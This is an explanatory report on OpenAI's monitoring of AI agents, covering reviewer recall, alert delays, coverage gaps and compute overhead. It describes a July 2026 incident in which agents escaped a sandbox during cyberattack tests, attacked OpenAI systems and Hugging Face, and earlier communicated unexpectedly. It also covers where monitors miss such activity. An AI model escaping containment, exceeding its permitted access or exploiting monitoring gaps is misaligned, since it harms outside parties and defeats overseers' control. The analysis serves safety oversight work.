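OpenAI could run the second layer with less compute by using a smaller reviewer. It tested three versions of GPT-5.6 as reviewers: Luna, Terra and Sol, from least to most capable. The test used recorded incidents involving real agent actions, rather than the simulated attacks that OpenAI also uses for testing. An incident counted as caught if the reviewer gave it the highest alert level.

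If each model judged each incident once, 93 is the smallest number of incidents that could produce all three percentages. The counts and 95% intervals below assume 93 incidents.

| Reviewer | Incidents caught | Count out of 93 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4% | 19 | 13% to 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4% | 59 | 53% to 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.6% | 74 | 70% to 87% |

The gap between Luna and the other two is far too large to be due to chance. Sol's lead over Terra is probably real too, but its size is uncertain.

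OpenAI cautions that it tuned the reviewer's prompt for Sol, so the smaller models might do better with their own prompts. The result also depends on how readily each model uses the highest alert level. A model that recognised an incident but rated it one level lower would count as having missed it, although a lower-level alert could still lead someone to look at the case.

Recorded incidents are also an incomplete test because they exclude any that nobody noticed. Those are probably harder to detect, so even Sol's recall in use may be lower than 79.6%. The test would also favour Sol if monitors based on it found some of the recorded incidents.

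Even with these reservations, a small reviewer looks like a poor way to save compute here. Suppose Terra needs a third as much compute as Sol, and Luna a tenth. In the example above, switching from Sol to Terra would reduce the total overhead from 18% to about 13%, and switching to Luna would reduce it to about 11%. Luna would therefore save about 40% of the monitoring compute but lose about three quarters of the detections at the highest level.

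Size mattered much less for the guard models that check ordinary prompts, where an 8-billion-parameter guard did as well as the best general model. This is possibly because a harmful prompt is often recognisable from its words, while whether an agent's command is harmless or serious can depend on what the agent was allowed to do, which the reviewer has to work out from a long record.

A better reviewer can't make up for weak probes, though. If the probes flagged 90% of incidents and Sol caught 79.6% of those, the two layers together would catch 71.6%. The random check would add only 0.4 percentage points.

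### Time to detection in the Hugging Face breach

For an asynchronous monitor, the important delay is the time between the start of the harmful activity and the alert. OpenAI measured this delay by replaying the July 2026 breach.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. They worked in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet, and OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. While trying to solve the tests, the agents got out of the sandbox and attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. The research model was responsible for much of the activity.

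In the replay, the monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they compromised any outside system. Even if nobody had looked at the alert for 12 hours, OpenAI would still have had 18 hours to stop the agents.

The replay is good evidence that the records contained enough information to raise an alarm. It is weaker evidence about future incidents, because it covers a single breach and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after learning what had happened. It also can't show how many false alarms the same settings would produce on ordinary work.

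An alert also has to lead to action. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. The technical report describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July.

OpenAI has since set a rule for the most serious alerts. When the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

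OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the concerning activity. If the probes take two hours to react to something, that delay doesn't count towards the target. With the teams' 30 minutes added, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the first detection even if everyone met the targets.

Faster detection can also require more compute. Suppose an agent's session grows to a million tokens. A reviewer that reads it once, at the end, processes a million tokens but may flag misbehavior hours late. If it rereads everything after each 100,000 tokens, it processes 5.5 million. Keeping the KV cache between reviews would cut this to a million, but the cache would occupy memory for the whole session. Probes that run at every token ease this tradeoff because they can trigger a review as soon as something looks wrong.

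### Harms that need a blocking check

Monitoring with a delay of 30 to 60 minutes can still interrupt an attack that takes many steps over hours or days, as the July breach did. It may also stop an agent that is slowly copying a large dataset, or limit damage that staff can undo from a backup.

Many harmful actions take only seconds. An agent needs only a single step to send a password to an outside server, delete data that has no backup or publish a private file. An agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 120 actions an hour, and a group of 100 such agents takes 12,000. In the replay, the alert came too late to prevent the escape from the sandbox.

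These actions need a blocking check. The developer can also remove the agent's ability to take them, for example by cutting its internet connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, accordingly lists sandboxing and blocking safeguards separately from monitoring.

OpenAI gives similar advice to developers who build agents on its models. Its guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes an asynchronous monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. The guide warns that an action may already have finished by then and that stopping the conversation does not undo it. It recommends requiring human approval for consequential actions.

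The system can stop a conversation automatically only if it recognises later requests as part of that conversation. If a customer's software doesn't preserve the context needed for this, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the agent. False alarms are also a problem, since developers have no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. OpenAI notes that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and that the monitor can miss problems.

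### Coverage before accuracy

The monitoring system missed the July breach because it was not running on the tests involved. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its internal coding agents, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The system read the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool outputs, and covered more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic. The uncovered traffic was mainly in unusual or local setups. This coverage does not show whether cyberattack tests on another part of the network were secure.

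Before the breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest workloads. It did not monitor all the other training and testing in which models could use tools. This was a reasonable way to save compute if the company had ranked the risks correctly, but the breach came from a workload it wasn't monitoring.

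A monitor's overall recall is its recall on the traffic it checks, multiplied by the share of bad cases that occur in that traffic. If half of all serious incidents happened in unmonitored work, a reviewer that caught 79.6% of the rest would catch about 40% overall. In that case, replacing Terra with Sol would raise overall recall by 8 percentage points, while extending Terra to all the work would raise it by 32. A better reviewer would not have helped in July, when none of the relevant tests were monitored.

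OpenAI now requires the system for any model at least as capable as Sol in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results on the tasks it tries. In August, the company extended the requirement to every use of tools by Astra, a more capable model it had not yet released. The general rule would have covered the July tests, since they were evaluations with tools and one of the two models was Sol.

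Henry also notes that the investigators worked mainly from transcripts and the agents' written reasoning, and could not run the research model again. He found no mention of activations in either METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's own, and argues that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had read its internals. The new system reads both activations and text. If a future model writes down less of its reasoning, the probes can still read its activations, but the reviewer will have less evidence for judging whether the probes' flags are correct.

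### The 20% overhead

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (running a model to produce output). This overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads.

The 20% overhead applies only to work that the system covers, not to OpenAI's total compute. A reinforcement learning run spends part of its compute generating attempts and the rest updating the model's weights. If generating attempts took 70% of the compute, a 20% overhead on that part would add 14% to the run.

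OpenAI's 20% overhead estimate is much higher than the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for its weapons classifiers, but the systems do different jobs. Anthropic's classifier checks an exchange for a few kinds of dangerous content, while OpenAI's layers must determine whether a long series of actions was authorised, and the later layers carry out investigations. Randomly reviewing 5% of unflagged cases could by itself add about 5% to inference compute if the reviewer were as large as the monitored model. OpenAI published the 20% estimate two months before its detailed description of the layers, so the current overhead may be different.

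OpenAI is paying for the overhead itself and will not bill it to customers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports more narrowly that a spokesperson ruled out passing on the costs directly. eWeek expects the extra compute to reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to develop models of this kind.

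Monitoring also slows the company's research. With a fixed number of processors, a 20% overhead reduces the monitored inference it can run to 1/1.2, or 83%, of the previous amount. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and extended the monitoring to more of them. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.
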